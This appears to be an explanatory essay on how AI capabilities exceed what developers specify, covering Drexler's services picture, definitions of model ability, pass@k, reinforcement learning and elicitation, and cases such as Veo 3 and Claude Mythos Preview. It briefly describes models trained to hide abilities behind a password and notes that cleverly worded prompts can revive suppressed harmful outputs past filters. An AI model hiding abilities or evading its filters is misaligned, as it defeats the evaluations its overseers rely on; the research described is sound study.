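# Capabilities specified for an AI service and capabilities found after training

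## What did the services picture assume about what each AI service can do?

An AI service is a computer system that uses artificial intelligence to deliver bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. "Bounded" means that the job has an end, as when a website finishes translating a Finnish text into English. A service's client can also be another program, as with the software that picks out pedestrians in a self-driving car's camera images. A service's specified capabilities are the abilities its developers set out to give it and tell customers about. For much of the history of AI, these were also a fair guide to everything a system could do; a chess program, for example, just played chess. They are a much worse guide now because most services run on general models, which developers train on broad data and then use for many different tasks. People keep finding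 abilities in these models that the developers neither aimed for nor documented, which are called discovered capabilities. Anyone who has to vouch for a service, whether they sell it, buy it or regulate it, needs some idea of how far its abilities may exceed what its developers specified.

The case for expecting only a small gap between the capabilities specified for an AI service and those found after training comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which appeared just before general models became dominant. Drexler described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each focused on its own task. He called this Comprehensive AI Services and offered it as an alternative to a picture then common among people worried about AI, in which a single agent with general abilities and its own goals improves itself until it surpasses humanity. In a summary also titled *Reframing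 Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah (2019) explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role here as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". No single service can do everything, but the collection can, because one of the services builds a new service whenever somebody brings a new task.

The services picture is appealing partly because it implies that each service can do its own job and little else. If that is true, people can know a good deal about a world full of services, even very powerful ones.

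### Building a service

In Shah's summary of the procedure, researchers consider a problem, define a space of possible systems, write down an objective, and run an optimisation technique that searches the space for a system that scores well. Drexler adds the stages before and after these, and his most frequent example is translation. The developers choose the task, which is to turn text in one language into text in another. They gather pairs of sentences with the same meaning (Google trained one such system on tens of millions of pairs) and assemble a design, often from existing parts. They set an objective, a number that rises as the output gets closer to a good translation and, if they care about cost, falls as the system uses more computing. An optimisation algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the system's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the score. The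 developers test the result, revise it, test it again and deploy it, then apply what they learn from its use to the next version.

The data, the objective and the limits on computing define the task implicitly, without anyone writing down what translation is, and Drexler thought that was good enough. He also stressed that learning can stop when development stops, so that each released version is a fixed piece of software and customers get the same system that the developers tested.

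Still, developers test a translation system on translation, not on route planning. If they are confident that it cannot plan a route, that confidence must come from something other than the test results.

### The cost argument

It can't come from looking inside, either. Drexler granted that deep-learning systems are opaque, in that they turn numbers into other numbers by steps that people mostly cannot interpret, and he advised against counting on that to change. His argument looks instead at the pressures that shape a system during development. It runs roughly as follows:

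1. Developers optimise a service for a bounded task and count the resources it uses as a cost.
2. An ability that does not help with the task still uses resources: room in the model, time in training, computation in use.
3. Optimisation under such a cost removes whatever uses resources without improving the result, and stronger optimisation removes more of it.
4. The finished service will therefore lack abilities that lie far from its task, even if nobody can say exactly where its abilities end.

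AI services were expected to be specialised in the way that vehicles are. A car optimised for racing cannot carry a load of passengers, and a bus will not set a speed record. Drexler called the scope of an AI system's competencies "fuzzy, yet bounded". A translation system might turn out to be decent at a nearby task such as fixing spelling, and its makers might not know. But he expected competencies far from the task to be "reliably absent". A vision system would not prove theorems, a translation system would not guide a vehicle or plan its path, and an efficient path-planning system would not translate. He applied the same reasoning to very capable systems that help to build other AI systems, whose optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

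The strength of this argument depends on how unneeded abilities are supposed to be removed. In an ordinary neural network of a given size, each run takes about the same amount of computing whatever the weights encode, so removing a stray ability saves little or no computing. The pressure to remove it has to come from limiting the network's size. If developers shrink a translation network until its translations begin to suffer, any capacity used for planning routes is capacity lost to translation. In a network with spare capacity, the pressure is weak. Drexler's partial answer was that developers can penalize computing more heavily than its market price would justify, specifically to remove what the task does not need. But then the bound on a service's abilities holds only if its developers choose to do this.

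If an ability is a by-product of something the task requires, and takes no extra resources, optimisation creates no pressure to remove it. Drexler's most careful wording allows for such by-products. He said that a service might perform unknown tasks, but not tasks that both require substantial resources and are irrelevant to what its clients want. This is a much weaker claim than "reliably absent". Whether route planning would require substantial resources for a system that has already learned to translate well is an empirical question, and how different the two jobs are for humans may be a poor guide to the answer.

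He also expected surprises, predicting that researchers would eagerly look for unexpected abilities and that small surprises would come before large ones. One of his examples was a game-playing system that learned to bounce the ball around behind the wall of bricks in the Atari game Breakout, which is only a clever way of doing the assigned task. Another was the discovery that researchers could solve word analogies by doing arithmetic on the numerical codes that a system had learned for words. That looks more like a by-product that required no extra effort, and his cost argument is weakest for cases like this.

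The services picture rests on the belief that the most efficient way to get a good translator is to build a system specifically for translation. Drexler defended this belief by pointing out that learning transferred poorly even between similar video games, so he saw no reason to train a single system both to make witty conversation and to drive. He called generality "a challenge, not a default". Shah was not persuaded. He had concluded from deep learning that systems trained end to end on a whole problem tend to beat systems that people assemble from designed parts, and he expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one. Either view was reasonable given the evidence in early 2019.

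### Limits that do not depend on cost

The cost argument allows for services with broad knowledge, and Drexler thought translation would require it. To translate well across all subjects, he argued, a system needs to know about sport, chemistry, cultural references and human motives, and he expected developers to build in more and more such knowledge. He described a Google system in which one network translated twelve language pairs nearly as well as the best single-pair models. It had 278 million parameters (adjustable weights), no more than Google's model for a single pair. The network encoded sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whichever language they came from.

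So the knowledge can be broad while the task stays narrow. The system takes in a string of text and gives back a string of text, and training has shaped it to make the second a translation of the first. This claim survives even if optimisation never removes anything. It also promises less, because it concerns what the service does in normal operation and leaves open what its network could do if someone found another way to address it. A system that knows enough chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook has at least some of what it takes to answer a chemistry question. And the form of the input and output does not do much to rule that out, since a chatbot also takes in text and gives back text. The training has to keep the task narrow. (The Google example cuts another way too. It was an early sign that one network could take on many jobs for about the price of one, although the jobs were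 all translation.)

Drexler's other independent limit is on the information available to the system. A service cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, and if developers keep something out of both the training data and the inputs, the system can recover it only by inference. Inference has limits too, since nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Developers can also separate memory from the rest of the system, so that a service keeps nothing from one job to the next. A component also cannot pass information it does not have to other components, however it encodes its messages.

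These limits would hold no matter how bloated or wasteful the system was. A translation service with no access to traffic reports cannot steer a lorry around this morning's accident, even if it might plan routes well in principle. The limits restrict what the service can accomplish, which is often what matters for safety. They are harder to apply, though, to a model that has already learned from a large part of the public internet before anyone decides what service it will provide.

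### The arrival of general models

A month after *Reframing Superintelligence* came out, the AI company OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2, and within a few years developers were building services in a different order. They now begin with pretraining, in which an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights of a large network so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Nobody chooses a practical task at this stage, but the text includes bilingual phrasebooks, mathematical proofs and directions to the station, and predicting each of these well requires a different ability. The result is a general model, also called a foundation model.

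Developers can turn a trained model into a service in several ways. The simplest is to write a prompt, which is text that the model receives as input and may contain an instruction, some examples or a long document. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which changes its weights through further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical conversations or examples of instructions followed well. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model can then write a search query, receive the results as new input and select its next action.

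A firm that wants to offer translation can therefore skip most of the classic procedure. It writes a prompt that tells a general model to translate whatever follows, and it builds a web page where customers can enter text. The resulting service fits the definition of an AI service, with bounded results, resources and time, but the model behind it can also write out a proof or suggest a route across town.

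The cost argument's logic about waste may still hold, but its starting assumption, that developers optimise a system for a single task, doesn't fit a general model. If developers optimise a system for translation alone, under a tight budget, it might have no route planning in it. A general model that does both is not a counterexample, because no one optimised it for translation alone. Its owner can sell route planning to somebody else. An ability that one service doesn't need no longer counts as waste when another service uses it, so no pressure to remove it builds up.

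Richard Ngo (2019) anticipated this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a few weeks before GPT-2. He observed that people use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do. If many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to unify them in one system, and more efficient still if that system could pick up new tasks quickly, without retraining. His objection is strong because he accepts Drexler's premise that efficiency decides what gets built and draws the opposite conclusion from it.

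Four years later Matthew Barnett, who works on forecasting AI, wrote that the 2019 account had given him the impression, though perhaps not the intended one, that developers would train a model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing as possible to do the task adequately. He argued that this made sense while training was cheap, but not when adequate performance takes something like 10^25 arithmetic operations. In his invented example, automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, while creating a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The two routes cost the same for one task. Two tasks cost $2 trillion separately but $1.001 trillion with a general model, and a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion separately but about $1.1 trillion with a general model.

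Let S be the cost of building one specialist, F the cost of the general model, a the cost of adapting it to a task, and k the number of tasks. The general route is cheaper when F + ka is less than kS, or equivalently when k is greater than F/(S − a). With Barnett's numbers, it is cheaper from the second task on. The exact numbers don't matter much, because reuse is cheaper as long as adaptation is cheap compared with training a specialist and there are enough tasks to spread the initial cost over.

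Models also cost money to run, and Barnett expected some specialisation to return because a large general model costs more per use than a small one. If compressing a model for one task costs C and then saves d on every use, the company recovers its cost after C/d uses. A popular translation service could reach that point quickly. A chief executive's work, Barnett's contrasting example, draws on so many abilities that compression might never be worthwhile. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to Drexler's more recent essays, lists a related idea among their themes, that coordinated small models might outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. The cost argument for specialisation therefore still applies to some services, but only after a general model has been trained. It is also weaker at that stage, because a company that compresses a model while keeping its translation scores up has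 no reason to preserve the other abilities, but may not have removed them.

Barnett also concluded that if nearly every service is built from one of a few base models, a problem in a base model can appear in services across the economy. The same is presumably true of abilities, so discovering that one service can do something unexpected suggests that others built from the same base model may be able to do it too.

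Drexler reviewed his own work section by section in the same year. He admitted that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had shown how a single general technology could provide many distinct ones. He still thought the picture held, because developers adapt general models to particular tasks with fine-tuning, further training and prompts to get better, cheaper and more reliable results. As he put it, "Generality facilitates specialization". He also conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that the success of broad single systems significantly, though not decisively, undercut his claim that such systems would be too complex to be attractive. But he judged that current applications were consistent with what he had written in the section that contains "reliably absent".

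That verdict seems too generous. It is fair for the limits on information and memory, which developers can still impose, but it is hard to reconcile with the examples, at least for any translation service that runs on a general model. In 2019 "specialised" meant that a service lacked other abilities, whereas in 2023 it meant that the service had a particular job. Prompting a general model to act as a translator doesn't change its weights, and even fine-tuning starts from a network that already has the other abilities. Drexler's slogan is right about the jobs that services do, which is what matters to most customers most of the time. It is much less useful for working out what a service could do with an unusual input or a different scaffold.

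His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays, goes further in this direction and describes intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows. On that view, the limits on a service come mainly from the workflows people build around the model, and less from what training happened to leave out.

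## What does it mean to say that a model or a service has a capability?

A general model that a firm has set up as a translator never plans a route for a customer, though it might plan a good one if asked in the right way. Whether it "can" plan routes depends on what "can" means, and two simple definitions fail. One counts only what a system has already done, so nobody could discover an ability, because no ability would exist before its first use. The other counts anything a system might conceivably output, so a program that picks words at random could prove theorems, because it has a tiny chance of picking the right ones.

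Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose an intermediate view. They adapt an old idea in philosophy, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. In their version, which they call the conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because the analysis does not require a model to want or intend anything.

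### The conditional analysis

Nobody can observe an ability directly, so an evaluator needs a test consisting of a set of tasks and a rule for what counts as success. Such a test is easy to design for adding two-digit numbers. For translation, somebody has to choose the texts and decide who judges the results, and a poor choice means the test measures something else. Harding and Sharadin want the tasks to resemble the ones a model will meet in use. If the model will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain many such reviews.

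The evaluator also has to fix the background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the examples in it and the method for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. The paper's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and does not lose this ability when the lights go out. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another had the ability all along, so the definition requires only that the model succeed under *some* set of conditions.

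Because the definition uses the word "some", one successful prompt can establish that a model has an ability, but no number of failed prompts can establish that it lacks one, since the next prompt might work. A developer who reports that a model cannot do something has usually found only that it failed under the conditions somebody thought to try.

The word "trying" is meant to exclude lucky or irrelevant successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it is repeating the number rather than adding. Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at X if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X. They propose testing this by changing the input in two ways. A change that matters to the task should change the output, and any other change should not. If the evaluator replaces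 23 with 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while one that is repeating will still answer 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not change the answer.

This kind of check exposed a weakness in BERT, an early language model. BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude cues such as how many words the sentences shared. Its scores dropped when researchers wrote examples in which those cues favored the wrong answer.

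Finally, the evaluator discards the outputs that were not attempts and measures how often the rest succeed. The required success rate depends on the ability. One correct sum doesn't show that a model can do arithmetic, but a single piece of hate speech may be enough to worry a company. Discarding outputs also requires some care, because a model that attempts only ten of a thousand tasks and succeeds at nine has a 90% success rate, but ten attempts are very little evidence.

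The most awkward objection concerns training that stops a model from trying. Developers commonly use human ratings to discourage harmful outputs. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly leaves the ability intact and makes attempts rarer, which would explain why cleverly worded prompts can bring the behaviour back. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it still can. Philosophers raised the same problem about people decades ago. One possible repair is to require that the model have a real chance of producing some output that leads to success. That seems to me to fit ordinary usage, but it puts a probability into the definition, so someone has to decide how small a chance still counts.

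The test for trying has limits too, as those who proposed it acknowledge. It relies on behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two processes that always give the same outputs. It also needs changes that make no difference to the task, but in translation almost any change to the text requires a different result. In such cases an evaluator may have to examine the model's internal workings.

### The model and the service around it

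Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores every token that could come next. They count everything else as background, including the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the filters, the tools and the system prompt (text a developer inserts before the user's first message). They admit this boundary is largely a convention. Whatever stays fixed in every evaluation can reasonably count as part of the model, and a sufficiently elaborate scaffold may amount to a new model.

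Much more is fixed for a service than for a model. A customer of a translation website can change the input text but not the system prompt, the filter or the sampling method, so the service may lack an ability that its model has. The paper's example is a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The service then lacks an ability that the model still has, much as a person who can break vases can't break one wrapped in thick padding. Real filters let some harmful outputs through, in which case the service also has the ability, for anyone who finds the right wording.

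A service can also do things that its model can't. If a developer connects a model to a calculator, the service can multiply twelve-digit numbers, although the model only chooses to use the calculator and writes a correct request. Customers have no reason to care which component does the multiplying, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know what other services built on the same model can do, because the calculator doesn't come with the model.

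A latent ability is one that a model has but does not show in ordinary use. A specified ability is one that the developers intended, and a discovered ability is one that people found later. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability until the prompt contained a password. Those abilities were latent but not discovered, since the researchers had put them there. Conversely, a customer who connects a service to a new tool may discover that the service can do something for which the model had no latent ability.

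### Two successes in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model solves a particular programming problem in 2% of its attempts, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. The probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. For a success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here pass@10 is about 18% and pass@256 is over 99%.

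Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends a good deal on who or what picks out the successful attempt. Suppose the model succeeds on 2% of attempts. If the problem comes with automatic tests, a service can generate 100 programs, run the tests and return one that passes, which solves the problem 87% of the time. If the task is to translate a poem and nothing in the service can recognise a good translation, the customer gets one attempt with a 2% chance of success. An attacker who can check the results needs only one success, which takes fifty attempts on average.

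The calculation assumes that 2% is the success rate on a single problem. A benchmark score of 2% might instead mean that the model always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts would not help. k also needs a limit, because with unlimited attempts the random word-picker would count as able to prove every theorem. The sensible limit is the number of attempts a user could afford.

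### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same ambiguity lies behind a dispute about reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Their developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. This sharply raises first-attempt scores in mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

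Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the same models before reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts. On one set of held-out competition mathematics problems, training raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt, but lowered it from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model could solve 23 and a trained version could solve 19, all of them among those 23. The researchers concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely but had lost some rare ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, raised scores at every number of attempts.

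Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly would hit a given answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The original model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same general pattern.

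The pattern had exceptions. In one range of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original had not. On an easier mathematics set, all six models trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms scored slightly higher than the original model at 256 attempts. The evidence suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable, and gives weaker support to the claim that the original model set a strict limit on what they could solve.

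Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even while its pass@256 score falls. Training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is at least 1/8, which makes pass@256 indistinguishable from 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can narrow the model's range of solutions so that it stops solving other problems. Ordinary training made the model able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct attempt among the eight, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks.

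This is good evidence that a lower total doesn't rule out gains. It is weaker evidence that the model couldn't solve the newly solved problems at all before training, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% will show no success in 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Training might have raised that rate to 5%, which would look like a new ability in one table and better reliability in another.

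*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests why the two may not be real alternatives. 

The 2026 paper starts from the fact that solving a long problem requires getting every step right, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In an invented example with 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in about 8% of attempts, and at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

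The newest evidence for the view that training only improves reliability comes from a small experiment. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while an internal signal of reasoning errors stayed about equally easy to read throughout. But pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128. Most of the other evidence comes from fairly small open models and short training runs, so it may not carry over to the much larger runs at leading companies.

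When a service gives each customer one answer, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 60% is effectively a new ability for the customer. It isn't new to somebody assessing the original model, because a user willing to try many times and able to check the answers could already get the result. Evaluators therefore have a reason to look at rare successes, since an ability that appears once in 256 attempts today might become routine with a modest amount of further training.

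### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

It is harder to say whether a model has a capability when it fails at a task under every prompt anyone tries, then succeeds after fine-tuning on some examples. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned version as a new model, so its success does not strictly belong to the old one. But they add that if the fine-tuning took very little computation, the success is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. Longer training may teach the ability instead of eliciting it.

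Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference in bits of information. Before a model trains on each example, it assigns some probability to the correct answer. The cost of that answer is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.0145 bits at 99%. The researchers add up these costs over the first pass through the training set, then subtract what the finished model would pay on the same number of new examples:

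EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here n is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss on the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights just before it trains on that example, and θ* is its final weights. L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. The difference, called Excess Description Length, estimates how much the model learned from the training set that helps it with new examples.

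Donoway and colleagues explain this with Alice and Bob, who start with identical models and the same list of questions. Alice also has the answers. She can give Bob her trained model without sending any weights. She sends the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, and both of them train on each answer as it arrives. Answers the model already expects take few bits to send. Excess Description Length is the part of her message that improves the model's predictions on new questions.

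Excess Description Length can differ between models with identical test scores. In an invented example, two models answer yes-or-no questions with 50% confidence before training and 99% after training on 100 examples. The first jumps to 99% after one example, and its Excess Description Length is about 1 bit. The second stays at 50% for 60 examples before it jumps, and its Excess Description Length is about 59 bits. The first model apparently needed only to identify the task.

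One of the paper's toy cases is a check that the measure ignores mere effort. If the answers are random, with four equally likely options, each answer takes 2 bits to encode before training, and each new answer still takes 2 bits afterwards. For a thousand examples, the measure is 2,000 bits minus 2,000 bits, or zero, even if the model memorises the whole training set. In another toy case, a model may quickly learn to write "The answer is X". This looks like rapid progress but is little evidence that the model can find X, so the researchers recommend scoring only the answer itself.

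In the companion experiments, Donoway and colleagues report that when a model had first been taught multiplication in a different notation, training on a later task elicited an ability instead of teaching a new one, and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several families of models, reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often be enough to reach much of its best performance. Teaching a model to a similar level takes orders of magnitude more bits. Elicitation also requires changing few weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

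Researchers can even elicit some abilities without any outside answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pretrained models to label examples, searched for labels that were consistent and predictable from one another, and fine-tuned the same models on those labels. On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, this worked as well as training on the true labels, although simple prompting had often done no better than chance. The method failed when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun. A large language model can surely spot the word "sun", but it could not have learned from its training that the researchers wanted this. A little outside information may therefore be necessary even when the ability is present.

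These measurements make "already had the ability" a matter of degree, which seems more accurate than a yes or no. They also depend on the training algorithm, and Donoway and colleagues have so far developed the theory only for training on examples with known answers, so it does not settle the argument about reinforcement learning. A more basic limit for anyone trying to find out what a deployed service might do is that the calculation needs examples of the task, so they can only apply it to tasks they have already thought of.

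## How have abilities nobody trained for been found in general models?

People usually discover an unplanned ability in a general model by giving it a task its developers had not built it for and checking the result. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it can happen before or after release. Outside researchers found one ability this way in a language model that OpenAI was already selling. Google's own researchers found dozens in a video generator soon after its release, and Anthropic found one in a model it had not yet released.

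### Five words added to a prompt

In early 2022 the largest language models wrote fluent prose but did badly on arithmetic problems that take several steps. Researchers had partly fixed this by putting worked examples in the prompt, so that the model would imitate the working as well as the answers. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left the examples out. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue, which typically produced several lines of working. Then they sent the question and the working back to the model with a request for the final answer, and scored the first answer it gave. They used the same five words for all twelve test sets.

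The main model in "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions and that anyone could pay to use. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised its score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school word problems. Google's PaLM, which had not been tuned this way, rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, so the effect did not depend on OpenAI's tuning. Giving the OpenAI model eight worked examples instead raised its GSM8K score to 48.7%, but someone has to write suitable examples for each kind of problem. A GPT-3 model that other researchers had fine-tuned for these problems scored 33%.

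The added words hardly changed scores on one-step arithmetic problems and slightly lowered them on a set of common-sense questions. Much of the gain on some other tests came from a badly worded baseline. One test asked whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each either flipped it or left it alone. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but guessing would get about 50%, so the 12.8% can't be a fair measure of what the model could do. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer in a different way, the baseline was 53.8% and the step-by-step score was 87.8%, which is still a large gain but less than half the size. The GSM8K result barely changed under the same rewording.

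Users of today's reasoning models no longer need to add the five words, because developers train the models to write out their working, largely through the reinforcement learning described earlier. Developers now specify and sell this ability, which outsiders discovered in 2022. Written reasoning has also become a setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, discussed below, describes tests with "thinking" switched off, and in its index of overall capability Anthropic counts the same model with and without written reasoning as two separate models.

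### A video generator that solves mazes

Google DeepMind's Veo 3 generates eight-second videos from a written instruction and an optional starting picture. Google announced it in May 2025 and released it in July. By late September, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues had generated 18,384 videos to see what else the Veo models could do. They worked at Google DeepMind but used the same public interface as any customer. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reports their results.

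Researchers tested a video-generating model on tasks for which engineers had normally built specialised models, restating each task as a request for a video. For a maze, the starting picture showed a red circle at the entrance and a green one at the goal, and the instruction said that the red circle slides along the white path until it reaches the green one. A program then checked whether the red circle had passed through a wall. For segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a picture belong to which object, the researchers asked for a video in which each object turns a different flat colour.

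In a first round, the researchers tried 62 tasks, made twelve videos for each and judged the results themselves. They took one success as a sign that the model had the ability, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it was reliable. This standard is close to the conditional analysis and equally lenient.

The researchers measured seven tasks more carefully. On mazes with a five-by-five grid, Veo 3 produced at least one correct solution in ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier. If all the mazes were equally hard, these figures would mean success rates per attempt of about 14% for Veo 3 and 1.5% for Veo 2. Because mazes differ in difficulty, the true averages may be somewhat higher, but a customer who made only one video would often not get a correct route.

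In segmentation, Veo 3 reached an average overlap of 0.74 with the correct outlines, where 1 is perfect, but that figure uses the best frame from ten videos, and picking that frame requires already knowing the correct outlines. In edge detection it scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialised model. It did worse than guessing on visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating an object. Small changes in the wording of a prompt also had a large effect on scores. On one set of symmetry puzzles, the best prompt beat the worst by 64 percentage points. Wiedemer and colleagues reasonably treat all their scores, including the failures, as a lower bound on what the model can do.

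It is also somewhat unclear which component had the abilities. Google's interface passes each instruction to a language model, which rewrites it before the video model receives it. When the service completed a simple Sudoku, the language model had probably worked out the digits and described the finished grid, so the video model only had to draw it. The researchers therefore treated the two components as a single system. They also gave some of the pictures directly to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable language model that accepts images, and it could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot-navigation task. This is good evidence that the ability to do those tasks came from the video model, provided the rewriter was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers did not run this check on most of the other tasks.

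A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical about the same model, Veo 3, in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*. Five specialists chose problems from existing benchmarks in twelve categories, including geometry, physics and chart reading, and the researchers generated six videos for each problem. Veo 3 could pick out a prominent object and trace a short path with few branches, though not every time. It lost track of small objects in cluttered scenes, produced impossible shapes when asked to fold a flat pattern into a solid, and failed almost every time on long routes with many turns. The researchers concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

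The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Guo and colleagues used harder problems and asked whether anyone could depend on the answers, while the Google team asked whether the ability was there at all. Veo 3 can solve small mazes, for example, but would make a poor route-planning service. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds 14% of the time will fail six times in a row about 40% of the time, but twelve times in a row only about 16% of the time. The same weak ability could therefore easily show up in one study and be missed in the other.

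### A security skill found before release

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on February 24, 2026. In testing, the company found that the model could locate previously unknown flaws in widely used software and show that they were exploitable, with very little human guidance. On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and offered it only to selected partners, largely because of this skill.

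The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), calls the model's cybersecurity capabilities "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means working through a long task by itself, using tools. In another statement, Anthropic reasoned that a model that can understand and modify complex software will also be able to find and fix that software's weak points. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), citing the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous skills, says explicitly that the company did not train the model for this purpose and that the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

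Anthropic had trouble measuring the skill because existing tests were too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 security puzzles taken from a standard benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later reported results from a harder benchmark of 898 tasks based on flaws that had since been fixed. Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, at 15.

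Those researchers work for Anthropic, but outside organisations also found a large improvement. Britain's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. It solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

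Most of those benchmarks measure what a model can do with a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding new ones. Companies with access to it reported far more flaws than usual, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Older models might have found many of the same flaws given equally well-funded searches. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

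*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post that its author labels highly speculative, suggests that the security skill was planned and that Anthropic had for the first time made security tasks a serious part of the model's reinforcement learning. Such tasks suit this kind of training because a program can easily check whether the model has succeeded. The model also improved much more in security than in most other fields, and according to the post, a spike in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill.

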